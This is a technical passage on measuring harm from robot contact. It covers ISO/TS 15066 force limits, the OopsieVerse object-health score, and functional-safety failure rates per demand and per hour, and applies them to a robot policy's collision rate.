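DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits by body region. Some of the force limits are:

| Body region | Quasi-static | Transient |
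| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit |

The factor of two is cautious, since the studies behind it usually found a larger one. (Fan and colleagues borrowed this factor to set their "severe" force level in SafeVLA-Bench, although it applies to contact with people.)

With these limits, equal contact time doesn't mean equal harm. Here are four ways for a robot to touch a hand for 0.9 seconds in total, judged by force alone:

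| Contact | Events | Within the limits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three bumps of 0.3 s at 200 N | 3 | Yes |
| One clamping contact of 0.9 s at 200 N | 1 | No |
| Nine bumps of 0.1 s at 300 N | 9 | No |
| One clamping contact of 0.9 s at 130 N | 1 | Yes |

Contact time can't separate the acceptable cases from the others, and neither can the number of events.

A single contact can also fall under both limits. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a European test protocol for clamping, applies the transient limit to the first 500 milliseconds and the quasi-static limit after that. The force on a trapped hand may therefore peak at 250 N at the start, but it has to drop to 140 N or less within half a second.

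Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines quasi-static and transient contact twice. One pair of definitions depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also mentions duration. If a robot traps a hand but backs off after 0.2 seconds, the contact is quasi-static under the first pair and fits neither definition in the second, so the limit could be 140 N or 280 N.

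A trapped hand absorbs more energy than a free one. In the simple collision model that Zanella and colleagues analyse, when an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a free hand of 0.6 kg, about 6% of the arm's energy goes into compressing the hand. If the hand can't move, nearly all of the energy does. Anyone applying the limits to a robot's contact log would need to know the force, the duration and whether the body part could move away.

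The log would also need much finer time resolution than a typical control step provides. DGUV recommends measuring force at least 1,000 times a second, or at least 50 times per control step at 20 Hz.

### Harms that build up differently

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 protect people, and a wine glass needs different ones. But duration matters for objects too, and the most useful count depends on how the harm builds up:

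| How harm builds up | Example | Most useful count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one impact | A glass cracks | Impacts above a force limit |
| With time | A paper cup buckles, or plastic softens near a fire | Seconds above a load or temperature limit |
| With repetition | A drawer runner wears out | All contacts, including light ones |

Even these counts are simplifications. A glass can shatter only once, so a flag for each broken object would be better than a count that includes further blows to the pieces. In sustained contact with people, earlier loading, fatigue and recovery all matter too, according to *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). Two ten-second squeezes an hour apart may do less harm than one twenty-second squeeze, though the total contact time is the same.

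These limits apply to each contact separately and account less for repetition. ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2025), which covers machinery in general, groups contacts by frequency as well as type, but ISO hasn't published a final version.

### OopsieVerse's health score

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, combine several kinds of harm in one score. Their software gives every object in a simulated home a health of 100 and reduces it at each step by

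$$\Lambda \max(0,\; x - x_{\text{limit}})$$

The variable $x$ is the load on the object for mechanical damage, the temperature for heat damage, and the number of simulated liquid particles touching the object for fluid damage. Cold damage works the same way below a minimum temperature. The constant $\Lambda$ sets how quickly the object loses health once $x$ passes the limit. The software adds up the different kinds of damage and sets an object's health to that of its most damaged part.

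Suppose a glass has a limit of 20 N and loses 0.5 points per step for every newton above it. These invented contacts would then have the following effects:

| Contact | Contact steps | Events | Health lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One blow at 60 N | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| One lean at 24 N for ten steps | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| A thousand one-step touches at 15 N | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The score can assign equal harm to a short, hard blow and a long, gentle lean, which none of the four basic counts can do in general. But it doesn't model wear, because loads below the limit add nothing to the score, however often they recur.

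Balaji and colleagues also weight impacts and sustained loads separately, since a paper cup survives a knock better than a squeeze. Their software compares the direction of each contact force with the direction of the object's acceleration to tell the two apart. This method resembles the standard's distinction between a body part that can recoil and one that can't, but it doesn't need a time boundary.

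The score can also include harm that occurs after the robot has left. If an arm spills water on a laptop and moves away, the laptop keeps losing health for as long as enough water touches it. A log of contact between the arm and the laptop would be empty.

The score's formula has no term for step length, so halving the simulation step doubles the damage from the same lean unless the user also halves $\Lambda$. Users have to set the limits and rates by hand for each part of each object. Balaji and colleagues describe the damage models as approximations.

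In tests on eight household tasks, the VLA GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but it did so without damage in only 4% of episodes. It moved an object from a counter to a microwave in 20% of episodes. None of these successes caused damage, but the average health was 29, so the damage came from the failed episodes.

Average health also has a weakness. It is taken over the whole episode, so it depends on when the damage happens. An object that loses 50 points at the start has an average health of about 50, while one that loses 50 points in the last second has an average close to 100, even though both end the episode with the same health.

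Some evidence suggests that the score is related to real harm. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations after discarding every episode in which any object's health fell below 95, and another only on demonstrations from people who couldn't see the health scores. They tested both on a real arm, where simulated health isn't available, so they counted visible harm, such as toppled fragile objects and water spilled on a laptop. This occurred in 3 of 20 trials with the first policy and 15 of 20 with the second. The two policies completed the task about equally often.

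The filter was not the only difference between the training sets, because the filtered set could also include demonstrations from people who saw the health scores. Still, both differences come from the health score, and the reduction is large. The filter is an episode flag, and it works here because the health score first separates serious damage from harmless contact.

### Failures per demand and per hour

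A violation rate needs a suitable denominator as well as a good measure of harm. Engineers who design alarms, emergency stops and other protections choose the denominator according to how often the protection has to act. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the boundary at one use a year. Engineers measure the probability of failure each time someone needs the protection (a "demand") if that happens less often than once a year, and the number of failures per hour if it happens more often. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the same two measures.

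A rarely used protection can be broken for months without anyone noticing, so it is best judged by whether it works when needed. If a protection operates constantly, a dangerous failure can cause harm almost immediately, so the failure rate over time is a more useful measure.

One can convert between the two if the demand rate is known:

$$\text{hazards per hour} = \text{demands per hour} \times \text{probability of failure per demand}$$

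The same multiplication converts the violations per triggered event in *SAFEMANIP* into violations per hour.

Even in safety engineering, the choice of unit can change the requirement. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a gas drum with a valve that must open when the pressure gets too high. If it stays shut, a mechanical backup should open. The target is at most one accident in 10,000 years, and the published figures imply that the backup fails once in 100 demands.

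Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. With two demands a year, the valve system may fail at most once in 200 demands, which requires level 2. With 20 demands a year, it may fail at most once in 2,000, which requires level 3. Measured per hour, the same target allows about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ failures however many demands there are, which requires only level 1. For protections used more than once a year, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 permits measuring failures per demand or per hour and, as Lundteigen and colleagues note, gives no guidance on which to choose.

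Robot safety functions are rated by dangerous failures per hour, which ISO 13849-1 uses to define performance levels from a to e. For the functions that limit a collaborative robot's force and speed, DGUV asks for level d, which means between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the industrial controls maker KEBA, the revised robot standard also accepts a rate below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour under a related standard. That limit is about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

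### From episodes to hours

Policy C, which rattles against the glass in rare bursts, touches it in 5% of its 20-second episodes. An hour of running time contains 180 such episodes, so its hourly rate is

$$180 \times 0.05 = 9 \text{ flagged episodes per hour}$$

The robot's 1.5 collision events per episode come to 270 per hour of running time. If the owner asks for only 30 tasks a day, the robot runs for ten minutes a day and averages 1.5 flagged episodes in that time.

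The mile is the agreed unit of exposure for driverless cars, and it also allows comparison with human drivers. Waymo, for example, publishes its injury crashes per million miles next to a benchmark for human drivers.

### Why a contact rate isn't a hardware failure rate

Policy C's nine flagged episodes per hour is nine million times the upper limit for performance level d, but the two rates count different things, so that factor doesn't measure how far the policy falls short of the standard. The limit applies to dangerous hardware failures, which leave a protection unable to work, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A policy can hit a glass while every motor, sensor and emergency stop works perfectly.

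The numbers also come from different evidence. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate the valve system's failure rate by adding the rates of its parts: $10^{-6}$ per hour for the pressure sensor, $10^{-7}$ for the controller and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the valve, or $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ in total. This treats failures as random events with a constant rate, whereas a policy's contacts depend on the room, the objects and the instruction. A policy might run for a year in an empty room without hitting anything, but make the same mistake every time at a crowded shelf. Adding a second sensor helps if the two rarely fail together, but a second copy of the same policy would probably make the same mistakes.

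Testing can't easily close the gap either. With 20-second episodes, a rate of $10^{-6}$ flagged episodes per hour is about one flagged episode in 180 million. A test of 1,000 episodes without any contact only shows, with 95% confidence, that the flag rate is below about 0.3%, or roughly one flagged episode every two hours.

In functional safety, the policy's contact rate is closer to a demand rate. Suppose a separate system stops the arm before it presses too hard, and fails once in 1,000 demands. If each of C's flagged episodes needs that protection, one episode would go unprotected about every 111 hours of running time. Halving either the policy's flag rate or the stop's failure probability would double that interval. This assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail in situations where the policy makes mistakes. A camera-based stop might break that assumption, because it may miss the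 same glass that the policy fails to detect.
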